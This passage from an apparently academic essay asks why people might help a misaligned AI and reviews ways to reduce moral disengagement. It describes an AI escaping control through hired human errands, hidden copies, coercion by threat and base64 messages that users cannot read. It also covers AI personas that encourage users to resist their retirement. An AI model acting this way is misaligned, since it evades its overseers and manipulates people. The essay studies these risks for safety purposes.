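Someone who runs a small errand for an AI and someone who smuggles a copy of it out of a laboratory probably need different excuses. The technician is somewhere between them. The table below sorts possible helpers into five kinds, though one person can be of several kinds at once. Its entries are educated guesses, since almost no one has studied people who knowingly helped a misaligned AI.

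| Helper | Form of help | What they know | Likely mechanisms | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who suspects but doesn't ask | Ignores an alert, passes on a message, keeps quiet | A few odd signs | Distortion of consequences, diffusion of responsibility | Experiments on willful ignorance; users who post AI messages they can't read |
| Paid helper | Runs errands, opens accounts, makes phone calls | The task and the pay, seldom the purpose | Displacement of responsibility, distortion of consequences | A website where AI agents hire people |
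| Person attached to an AI companion | Campaigns for it, spreads its messages, saves a copy | How it treats them, and warnings they may distrust | Moral justification, attribution of blame, distortion of consequences | The campaign to keep GPT-4o; users who post on behalf of AI personas |
| Developer who thinks the risk is worth taking | Keeps building, or lets a warning pass | More about the danger than the other helpers | Moral justification, advantageous comparison, diffusion of responsibility, distortion of consequences | Interviews with AI professionals |
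| Committed believer | Gives the AI access or a way out, at great personal cost | That it may take power from people, which they welcome | Moral justification, perhaps dehumanization, or no mechanism at all | Successionist writings, but hardly any acts |

This suggests a working hypothesis that shifting responsibility and discounting harm should matter most for small acts by many people, while moral justification should matter most for seriously risky acts by a few. A person doing a five-minute favor needs hardly any motive, so it is enough that nothing about it bothers him. A person risking prison needs a reason to act, such as a moral justification, and believing that the act probably won't hurt anyone gives him little reason to take that risk.

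### Errands for an unknown client

In 2026, a listing on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, offered €9 for a person to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto City Hall for ten minutes and film it. Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in *Hire a human* that somebody did it, although the listing didn't explain what the video was for.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings visible on the site on one day in February 2026, two weeks after it opened. The median pay was $25. At least 99 listings were posted through software channels rather than the web page, though a person may have been behind any of them. One account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body," and received 31 applications.

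Some listings should have made people suspicious. One poster offered $60 for help with one-time passcodes, which protect accounts from intruders, and 79 people applied. Another wanted someone to take a software engineer's place in job interviews and daily meetings, and required "discretion". But applying takes a moment, and the site had filled only a small share of its openings, so these figures don't show how many people would have done the work.

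They also don't show that anyone knowingly worked for an AI. The site labeled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software. Pérez Colomé reports that Iman YeckehZaare of MIT later counted 779 listings, 87% of which carried a human label that nobody could verify. When a person stood in a Budapest square with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", the client was an artist. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but most of the people who signed up may never have done a task.

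Nobody has asked these workers how they see their jobs. But the site's setup would make displacement and distortion easy, because there is always a client who gave the instruction, and the worker sees the task but not its purpose. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) speculates that future agents able to support themselves could hire people to help them persist and grow. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns against generalizing from the early figures until researchers have replicated them on other sites and at other times.

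An AI may not need its workers to make excuses. In a scenario that Mehta and Deshkumar describe, one worker opens verified accounts and a second poses as the accounts' owner, and neither knows the other exists. If both tasks look innocent, the workers have no reason to be suspicious, so they have nothing to excuse and aren't sympathizers.

Excuses start to matter when a worker begins to wonder what his work is for. Suppose he has done three odd errands for the same client, and the fourth is to photograph the back entrance of a data center. He could ask why the client wants the picture, but he might lose the job. In experiments on willful ignorance, many people chose not to find out how their choices would affect others, even when the information was free.

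### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days after users protested, and retired it in February 2026. In between, an OpenAI employee called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. The protest is therefore one of the closest real cases of people defending an AI that its maker wanted to withdraw.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it, for example at work. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Rights came up in 52% of posts that described the change with words like "forced", compared with 15% of posts that barely mentioned a loss of choice. However, only 31 posts used such words, and the 1,482 posts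 came from only 381 accounts.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign for eight months and collected 61,846 posts. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes, and a post could count under two headings:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| The way it talked and the quality of its answers | 31% |
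| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Public value and ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |

Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts. The percentages are approximate, because in a preliminary check on 200 posts, agreement between a human coder and the majority of five AI models ranged from a kappa of 0.52 to 0.80 across these six reasons.

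The campaign shows that affection, habit and a sense of unfairness can get thousands of people to speak up for an AI. It doesn't show moral disengagement, because asking a company to keep a product isn't wrong and so the campaigners had no moral standard to set aside. Neither Lai nor Wu looked for excuses.

How campaigners responded to the case against the model would be more revealing. OpenAI had withdrawn one GPT-4o update because it made the model too flattering, and later said it had improved GPT-5 by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. Someone who knows this and replies "it only ever helped me" may be ignoring harm to other users, or may just be describing their own experience.

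A small group of posts is closer to the technician's case. Wu counted 976 that asked for long-term preservation or independent use of the model, including some that called for OpenAI to publish its weights. Once many people had copies of the weights, no company could withdraw the model, however badly it behaved. Unlike the technician, who would act in secret, these users asked openly.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The model doesn't have to plan this. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that the AI personas that spread without moderation will tend to be those that claim consciousness, form bonds with users or make people feel protective. If he is right, sympathizers will often hear that an AI needs saving, and they could use that to justify helping it on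 moral grounds.

### Posting on behalf of a chatbot

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes users who worked hard to spread chatbot personas, which appeared mostly on GPT-4o in the spring and summer of 2025. They posted prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots and saved files that could restore their own. Some also published manifestos, partly so that future models would learn from them.

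The essay draws on a manual search of hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, but doesn't count how many fit the pattern. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish to people. Their users presumably no longer knew what the messages said, though anyone can decode base64 on a free website in seconds. This may be the closest real example of someone helping without asking what they are helping with. When decoded for the essay, the messages included commitments to non-violence.

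Readers disagreed about the users' motives. One suggested that they are misguided altruists who think they are giving humanitarian aid to beings in trouble. The author accepted that altruism and curiosity explain much of the users' behavior, but thought many also enjoyed feeling important, which the chatbot encouraged. Nobody in the discussion had interviewed the users.

People who sincerely believe that a suffering mind needs their help break none of their own standards by posting a manifesto for it, so they haven't morally disengaged. According to the essay, those who stopped most often did so because of a lie too blatant to overlook. This supports the reading that their belief was sincere, since someone who only wanted an excuse could have found another one.

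Although the essay calls most of these relationships parasitic, its author was touched by the commitments to non-violence and openly began storing encrypted copies of personas as a gesture of goodwill. This is probably harmless, but it shows that a person can see an AI as a possible danger and still feel that they owe it something.

### Why developers keep building

A developer who works on risky AI becomes a sympathizer only if she sees signs that a particular system is misaligned and is inclined to help it anyway, perhaps by ignoring a warning to avoid delaying the release.

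For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. When interviewees discussed responsibility for harms such as bias, they most often blamed the data. Simon, who sold AI customer service tools, described AI as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with nobody who understands the whole process or is fully accountable for it. Edward said AI is a collection of methods with no moral component, which leaves responsibility with whoever uses it.

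These answers resemble diffusion and displacement, but Simon may also be right that nobody understands the whole system. Other interviewees rejected such reasoning, including Manish, who said that developers can't "blindly close our eyes" and blame the data. The researchers didn't choose people who considered AI dangerous, so the interviews show which excuses are familiar in the industry but not how someone who fears a catastrophe justifies working toward it.

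Kulveit lists three reasons that such people give: the risk is low, the good guys should get there first, and they have to be close to the work to make it safer. Kulveit is a critic, and the list doesn't come from a survey. Each reason can be an honest judgment, but each can also serve as an excuse. The first can be a distortion of consequences, the second an advantageous comparison, and the third a moral justification.

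One way to test the argument about the good guys is to ask whether the developer would support a rule that also stopped her rivals. If she builds only because a worse company would otherwise get there first, she should welcome an agreement that slows everyone down. Some developers do. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Wu found that the signatories included the employee who had hoped GPT-4o would die. Signing a letter takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. But a developer who says she builds because of her rivals, yet opposes every agreement that would bind them, must have some other reason to build.

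### Believers with access

The evidence on committed believers is the thinnest. Successionists have written essays and attended a symposium, but they did not help an AI escape by doing so. Some justifications now also come from AI agents. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) quotes a post on a social network for AI agents that describes safety training as "artificial muzzles" and "a lobotomy". Other agents replied to the post, but it is addressed to humans, and a person who read it would find a moral justification and someone to blame.

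Believers are probably rare. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of respondents supported a guaranteed off switch. But someone can favor off switches in general and still make an exception for an AI they talk to regularly, and no published survey appears to cover whether people would help an AI against its owner's wishes.

How much it helps that believers are rare depends on where they work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adult in a million would risk prison for an AI. A country with 300 million adults would have 300 such people. If one adult in 10,000 has access to a powerful model, and believers are no more likely than others to have it, the expected number of believers with access is 300/10,000, or 0.03. But if successionism is much more common among people who build AI, as Kulveit expects, the number could be many times higher.

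### Testing the hypothesis

Some of these cases count against the working hypothesis. Thousands of people did something small by posting in support of GPT-4o, yet many of them gave moral reasons. That may be because people naturally appeal to fairness when trying to persuade others, and because they had no harm to excuse. Terpil, the arms dealer, is a harder case. He took serious risks for years without claiming any high purpose, avoiding the consequences and calling himself commercial. Money motivated him, whereas the hypothesis predicts that moral justification would.

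Discounted harm also helps people justify more than small acts. It appears in four of the five rows of the table because the damage a misaligned AI might do is uncertain and remote for almost everyone. The exception is the believer who welcomes the result and so doesn't need to discount the harm.

A narrower hypothesis fits better. Avoiding responsibility and discounting the harm should matter most when the act is small and the helper doesn't care about the AI. Moral justification should matter most when helping requires sacrifice and is unpaid. People who are fond of the AI may also use moral justification for small acts, since people like to think that someone they love deserves their help.

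An experiment could test this by asking people to hide a copy of an AI that has deceived its owner. Researchers would vary the cost of helping and the reason the AI offers. The hypothesis predicts a pattern like this one, again with invented numbers for the share who help:

| Cost to the participant | No reason | "I'll take the blame, and it's probably harmless" | "You would be saving a mind" |
|---|---|---|---|
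| One minute | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| A day's pay | 4% | 5% | 12% |

The hypothesis would be wrong if the appeal to save a mind worked best even for the one-minute favor, or if the offer to take the blame worked best when helping cost a day's pay. Records of real cases could also count against it. Moral justification would matter less than the hypothesis claims if people who took great risks for an AI, without pay, had written beforehand mostly about following its instructions and the small chance of harm.

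### Money, fear, affection and ignorance

I think an AI could get much of its help without any moral disengagement. People help because someone pays them, because they are afraid, because they are fond of the AI, or because they don't know what they are doing.

Ignorance would probably be the main reason people sided with a misaligned AI. In a survey of American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans. Many people who helped an AI would therefore not know that it might be misleading them. They would be morally disengaging only if they had reason to suspect something and deliberately avoided finding out.

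Money can motivate people, but it doesn't make an act seem acceptable. In the die-rolling experiments, people lied more after reading advice to lie and when they could leave the lie to a machine. The payment for lying stayed the same, so money alone can't explain those differences. It may still be enough for a worker who never objected to the task.

Fear can also make people help an AI without justifying it to themselves. If an AI threatened to publish a man's medical records, he might obey it while thinking that he was doing wrong. To test whether fear is his motive, the police could secure the records and see whether he stops helping. If he carries on, he has another reason.

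Affection is the hardest to separate from disengagement. A mother who hides her son from the police may know that he should face trial. In that case she hasn't disengaged from her standards, because she is breaking them knowingly. But affection also gives people a reason to believe that the person they love is harmless, so she may instead persuade herself that he didn't do it.

Nobody is paying or threatening the technician, and she has read the engineers' reasons, so the skeptic's best explanation for her actions is affection for the AI. She may like it enough to save it while still thinking that she shouldn't. Or affection may make her want to save it, but she does so only after convincing herself that a hidden copy wrongs nobody, which is moral disengagement.

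## Reducing moral disengagement and checking whether the effect lasts

If the technician hides the copy only because she has convinced herself that it wrongs nobody, taking that excuse away might stop her. Psychologists have tried to weaken people's excuses in schools, in sports clubs and on a website about war. These efforts can often lower scores on a moral disengagement questionnaire, at least for a while, but there is much less evidence that people then behave better.

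### Five ways to intervene

One kind of intervention strengthens moral self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can act on their own moral standards. The table shows how this kind and four others are meant to work.

| Intervention | What it should weaken | What a data center could do |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people to recognize the mechanisms | Any of the eight | Have staff practice spotting excuses such as "It's only a backup" |
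| Making victims vivid | Distortion of consequences, dehumanization | Describe in the deletion order who could get hurt, and how |
| Assigning personal responsibility | Displacement and diffusion of responsibility | Name one person who confirms that every copy is gone |
| Strengthening moral self-efficacy | The step from having an excuse to acting on it | Have staff rehearse refusing an AI's request |
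| Changing group norms | Excuses that colleagues share | Tell staff how many of their colleagues would report such a request |

The case for moral self-efficacy rests on surveys. Moral disengagement did not significantly predict misconduct among the Italian employees who trusted themselves to resist temptation. Paciello and colleagues also found that employees were less likely to become morally disengaged after misbehaving if they were more confident that they could look back at their own misconduct and learn from it. But nobody trained these employees, so the survey can't show that raising someone's confidence would help.

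Confidence in defending victims might even do harm when students are morally disengaged. *Moral disengagement and defender self efficacy as predictors* reports that disengaged Swedish students were especially likely to side with bullies if they felt able to defend a victim. Perhaps the skills that help a student defend a victim can also be used to support a bully.

Showing people the victims vividly may work best when combined with a rebuttal of their excuses. In *Food for Thought* (2020), participants first watched distressing scenes from animal farming and then had a dialog that countered the usual justifications for eating meat. Afterwards they were less willing to eat it, apparently because they were less morally disengaged. However, the researchers reported willingness rather than behavior, and many people who intend to give up meat still eat it.

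*A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement* suggests that people who learn of the harm after acting may disengage again to defend their decision. If so, the technician should hear about possible victims before she answers the AI.

### Lessons about excuses

In *Reducing moral disengagement mechanisms* (2014), Bustamante and Chaux compared two kinds of lesson for 116 Colombian ninth-graders. Students in one class practiced critical thinking and learned to question each other's excuses. Another class received persuasive messages and behavioral journalism, which presents true stories about people like the audience as examples to follow. A third class had neither. Moral justification and excuses for stealing fell significantly in the critical thinking class, compared with the other two.

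Only one class used each method, so the improvement could have come from a better teacher or a friendlier group of pupils. With only three classes, random assignment can't balance out such differences.

*The effectiveness of moral disengagement and social norms as anti-bullying components* (Tolmatcheff, Galand and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger trial with about 1,200 Belgian pupils aged 9 to 12. The researchers randomly assigned nine schools to lessons on moral disengagement, social norms or the environment. Each program took five hours. In the lessons on disengagement, pupils read stories about bullying and looked for the "little lies" the bullies told themselves to avoid guilt. The teacher then explained why these were false excuses.

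Pupils' disengagement fell by 0.46 in the researchers' statistical model, compared with the environment group. A fall of one unit in disengagement went with a fall of 0.33 in bullying, so the estimated benefit was

−0.46 × 0.33 ≈ −0.15

However, the rest of the program's estimated effect on bullying was +0.22, which more than canceled the benefit. The increase was in indirect bullying, such as gossip and exclusion. Tolmatcheff and colleagues suspect that some bullies ignored the lessons and switched to less noticeable methods. The increase was not statistically significant in a stricter check, so it may be a fluke. Even if it is, the trial doesn't show that the lessons reduced bullying overall.

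The estimated benefit is also uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned the lessons, but not how much each pupil's disengagement fell, so something else, such as making new friends that term, might have led pupils to give up both the excuses and the bullying. The pupils also reported their own behavior, one or two weeks after a teacher had told them which answers were wrong.

Results also depend on the teacher. Tolmatcheff, Veenstra and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Link Between Implementation Fidelity, Quality, and Effectiveness*, sent observers into the classrooms and found that disengagement fell more when teachers were clear and engaging. Following the lesson plan closely helped only when the teaching was weaker. A company that replaced a good trainer with slides might therefore lose much of the effect.

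Adults may be harder to change. *The rationalizing animal* describes an experiment in which training people to recognize moral disengagement in everyday situations did not make them less inclined to behave unethically. But the experiment had only 55 participants. With two equal groups, it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about half a standard deviation.

### Doping, and what happens six months later

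Some of the best evidence on whether effects last comes from programs against doping, the use of banned drugs or methods to perform better in sport. In *A moral intervention reduces doping likelihood in British and Greek athletes*, Kavussanu, Hurst and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 33 sports clubs with 303 athletes to one of two programs, each with six one-hour sessions. In the moral program, athletes heard real dopers' justifications and challenged them. The other program covered the rules, drug tests and health risks.

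The two programs did about equally well, although the researchers had expected the moral program to work better. Moral disengagement fell by half a point on a seven-point scale. Athletes also said they would be less likely to take a banned substance if nobody could catch them, and expected to feel guiltier if they did. None of these measures changed significantly over the next six months, although more than a fifth of the athletes did not complete the last survey.

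Every club received one of the two programs. Without an untreated group, we can't tell how much of the apparent lasting improvement in both groups would have happened anyway, or how many athletes had just learned what the researchers hoped to hear. The information program may also have included some moral teaching by accident, since its last session used stories of athletes who reported doping because it was the right thing to do.

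*Answering the call for values-based anti-doping education* describes a controlled study of a program for young elite athletes in Germany and Austria. Moral disengagement fell by 0.43 standard deviations more in the treated group than in the control group, and the treated athletes' scores were still lower three or four months later. Their anticipated guilt was also higher straight after the program, but the other outcomes did not improve compared with the control group.

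Kavussanu and colleagues mention a shorter anti-doping program, a single session run by UK Athletics, that reduced athletes' stated likelihood of doping by 0.2 standard deviations. The reduction had disappeared three months later. Several sessions may be necessary for a lasting effect, but the programs also differed in other ways.

The 2025 review *Effective Intervention Features of a Doping Prevention Program for Athletes* found five studies that measured moral disengagement, four of which reported a reduction. This count can mislead if the studies had no proper comparison. For example, *I RUN CLEAN Project* reports that disengagement fell among athletes and coaches over time, but the decline might have happened without the project.

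Even with a control group, it is easy to see an effect that isn't there. In *I Am on Top!*, a program for sports high schools, the treated students' average moral disengagement score fell from 1.77 to 1.61, a statistically significant change. The control group's fell from 1.64 to 1.57, which was not significant. These results don't show that the program worked, because the treated students started higher and the difference between the two falls was only 0.09, which could easily be chance.

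None of these results shows that fewer athletes took drugs. Athletes have good reasons to lie about doping, so researchers usually ask them what they would do in an imaginary situation.

### Support for war

Alfred McAlister tested a much quicker method in his 2001 paper *Moral Disengagement*. He randomly assigned 73 American students to read or hear messages that either encouraged excuses for military force or argued against them. The students' disengagement scores and their opinions of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia both moved in the direction of the message. The groups also differed in their willingness to sign letters about the bombing to their representative in Congress.

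Signing a letter is closer to real behavior than ticking a box. But McAlister measured everything right after the messages, so the effect may have disappeared within days.

He later helped to build a public website that gave visitors feedback on their justifications for war. Stelzig, Howard and colleagues (2007) report that 5,702 people took its first test and only 338 took the second. Those 338 became more resistant to disengagement, but the study had no control group. People who disliked the message had probably left, so we can't learn much about them from the 6% who stayed.

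### Changing what the group accepts

The Belgian lessons on social norms used the pupils' own opinions. In one example, 12 of 20 pupils thought most of their classmates considered it okay to exclude someone, but only two considered it okay themselves. Pupils compared the two numbers and made posters about what the class really believed.

These lessons reduced self-reported bullying by 0.18 in the same statistical model. Pupils' beliefs about what their classmates would accept did not change, so if the lessons worked, they must have worked in some other way. Popular bullies may have stopped because they feared losing status.

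A norm seems to change only the behavior it describes. In *Differential Effects of Friendship and School Norms on Adolescents' Defending*, information about what friends approve of made teenagers more likely to defend victims of online bullying, but no more willing to report the bullying. So telling the technician that her colleagues value honesty may not lead her to report the AI's message, and she would need to hear that they report such messages.

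Alan and Kubilay (2024), in *Empowering Adolescents to Transform Schools*, provide stronger evidence on conduct because they counted disciplinary incidents. They had well-connected older pupils teach a course to younger ones, on the theory that people persuade themselves when they teach others. Incidents fell among the pupils who taught and their friends. The program also gave the pupils who taught status, so the study doesn't show that they behaved better because they made fewer excuses.

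### The honesty pledge that failed

In 2012, Lisa Shu, Francesca Gino, Max Bazerman and two colleagues reported that people cheated less if they signed a statement of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. The appealing explanation was that signing first reminds people of their standards before they can lie, whereas by the time they reach the bottom they have found an excuse. Moving the signature cost nothing, and several government agencies did it.

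In 2020 the five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper, joined by two others, published six new experiments with nearly 5,800 people. Signing a form before filling it in, rather than after, did not make people more honest. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 over apparently fabricated data.

This failure concerns where people sign, so pledges themselves may still be useful. In 2024, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people who could evade a tax in a game played for money. Ten of the oaths significantly reduced evasion, and the best nearly halved it. An oath the technician takes on her first day at work may be less effective, because she might not remember it a year later when the AI writes to her.

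### When an intervention makes things worse

Kavussanu and colleagues mention an online program that tried to improve athletes' reasoning by giving them moral dilemmas about doping, but it made their attitudes to doping more favorable. This is possibly because a dilemma presents arguments for both sides, and some athletes may not have heard the arguments for doping before.

Bastian, in *Changing ethically troublesome behavior*, warns that drawing attention to a moral problem can change people's behavior but can also provoke resistance. In a study by Garandeau, Johander and colleagues (2026), 843 Finnish pupils imagined that they had bullied a classmate and watched a video of a teacher talking to them about it. The teacher condemned the bullying, appealed to their empathy, or did both. Pupils who felt that the teacher had called them a bad person were less inclined to stop, while those who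 noticed an appeal to empathy were more inclined to.

The pupils' character explains part of this, since more callous pupils were quicker to feel blamed. Still, it would be sensible for a manager to tell the technician how a hidden copy could harm people, rather than say that only a traitor would hide one.

Training might also supply people with excuses. Someone who learns the eight mechanisms could use them to justify his own conduct to himself, and could make those justifications sound less like excuses to an investigator. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

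### Measures for people who work with AI

Bandura argues that personal standards are not enough and that societies also need safeguards built into their institutions. Four such safeguards could apply to AI, but none has been tested on people whom an AI has asked for help.

A chatbot could challenge users' justifications. If a user said "I'm only keeping a backup," it might ask who ordered the deletion and why. The dialog about meat is the closest trial, and the participants who discussed their own conflicts with a critical chatbot were more willing to apologize. But the technician would need a chatbot that the AI in the data center can't influence. The chatbot should ask questions and let her decide, because people tend to follow an AI's moral advice even when the advice comes without reasons.

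An employer could replace general appeals to values with specific prohibitions. If told only to "act responsibly", the technician can decide that saving the AI is responsible. A rule such as "Do not keep a copy of a system after a deletion order, under any name" prevents that interpretation. Köbis and colleagues found that a specific ban reduced AI models' cheating more than a reminder about fairness did, but they didn't test employees. A ban also can't cover every case, and people may assume that whatever it leaves out is allowed.

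A company could name one person responsible for each important decision. If the technician's name appeared under the words "No copy remains", she would find it harder to think of herself as one of hundreds. This fits the experiments in which people behaved worse when they shared responsibility. However, the named person needs the power to refuse and enough time to check, or the company has only chosen someone to blame.

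Staff also need a protected way to report concerns. At one in the morning, the technician should be able to call someone outside the engineering team who can keep a switched-off copy in secure storage until others have reviewed the order. The company must promise not to punish her for calling, and keep that promise. Nobody needs to know whether she is sincere for this to help. She gets a hearing if she is worried about the AI's welfare, and she can no longer excuse hiding the copy by saying it was the only way to save it.

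### Planning a trial

Suppose a company wants to know whether training makes its technicians less likely to accept excuses for hiding an AI. It expects a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which means the average trained technician would be less likely to accept these excuses than about 58% of untrained technicians.

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 0.2² ≈ 393

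The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. The 0.842 comes from wanting 80% power, which means the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 20% chance of missing it.

If a quarter of the participants drop out before the follow-up, each group has to start with 393 / 0.75 = 524 people. Recruiting more people won't remove the bias if the technicians who hated the training are the ones who leave, because the results from those who remain will make the training look better than it was.

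The company would probably have to train whole teams, because colleagues talk to each other. People in the same team also tend to think alike, so 20 teammates provide less information than 20 strangers. If teams have 20 members and 5% of the variation in scores lies between teams, the company has to multiply its numbers by

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

Each group then needs about 1,020 people. Few companies have that many technicians, so several would have to run the trial together.

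The comparison group should get equally long training on an unrelated topic, like the Belgian pupils' environment lessons. Everyone should answer the questionnaire before the training, right after it and six months later. The researchers should announce in advance that the six-month comparison between the groups will be their main result. Stable scores in the trained group aren't enough to show a lasting effect, because the comparison group may catch up, as the two-week chatbot study showed.

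Finally, the trial should measure conduct. Six months after the training, each technician could work a simulated shift like the one proposed for testing the questionnaire, and the researchers could count how many hide a copy. To detect a fall from 20% to 15% in the share who do, about 900 people per group would have to finish the trial, before any allowance for teams. A smaller trial could detect a change in questionnaire scores, which may be one reason why researchers study scores so much more often than conduct.

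### Teaching people to dismiss an honest argument

The Belgian teachers could safely call the bullies' reasons false because hardly anyone defends bullying, but people disagree about whether war can be justified. The website told 75% of its visitors that they were at risk of moral disengagement, although some of them may have had carefully considered reasons for supporting a war. Dahl and Waltzer would say that such a test measures disagreement with the people who wrote it.

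The same could happen at an AI company. After a day of training on moral disengagement, a manager might hear Ruth say that the AI may be able to suffer and reply, "That's just moral justification." He would have named a mechanism without answering her argument, and the training would have given him an excuse to ignore possible suffering while feeling clear-sighted about it.

A trial can check for this by including some sincere, well-supported arguments among the excuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people label 50% of the excuses and 20% of the sincere arguments as moral disengagement before training, and 80% and 50% afterwards. They catch more excuses, but the gap is still 30 percentage points, so they have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart.

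Practicing on their own reasons may help people before they judge anyone else's. The manager could start with his reasons for ordering the deletion and ask whether he would accept them from a company he distrusts. When he talks to Ruth, he should answer what she said about suffering before he mentions moral disengagement.
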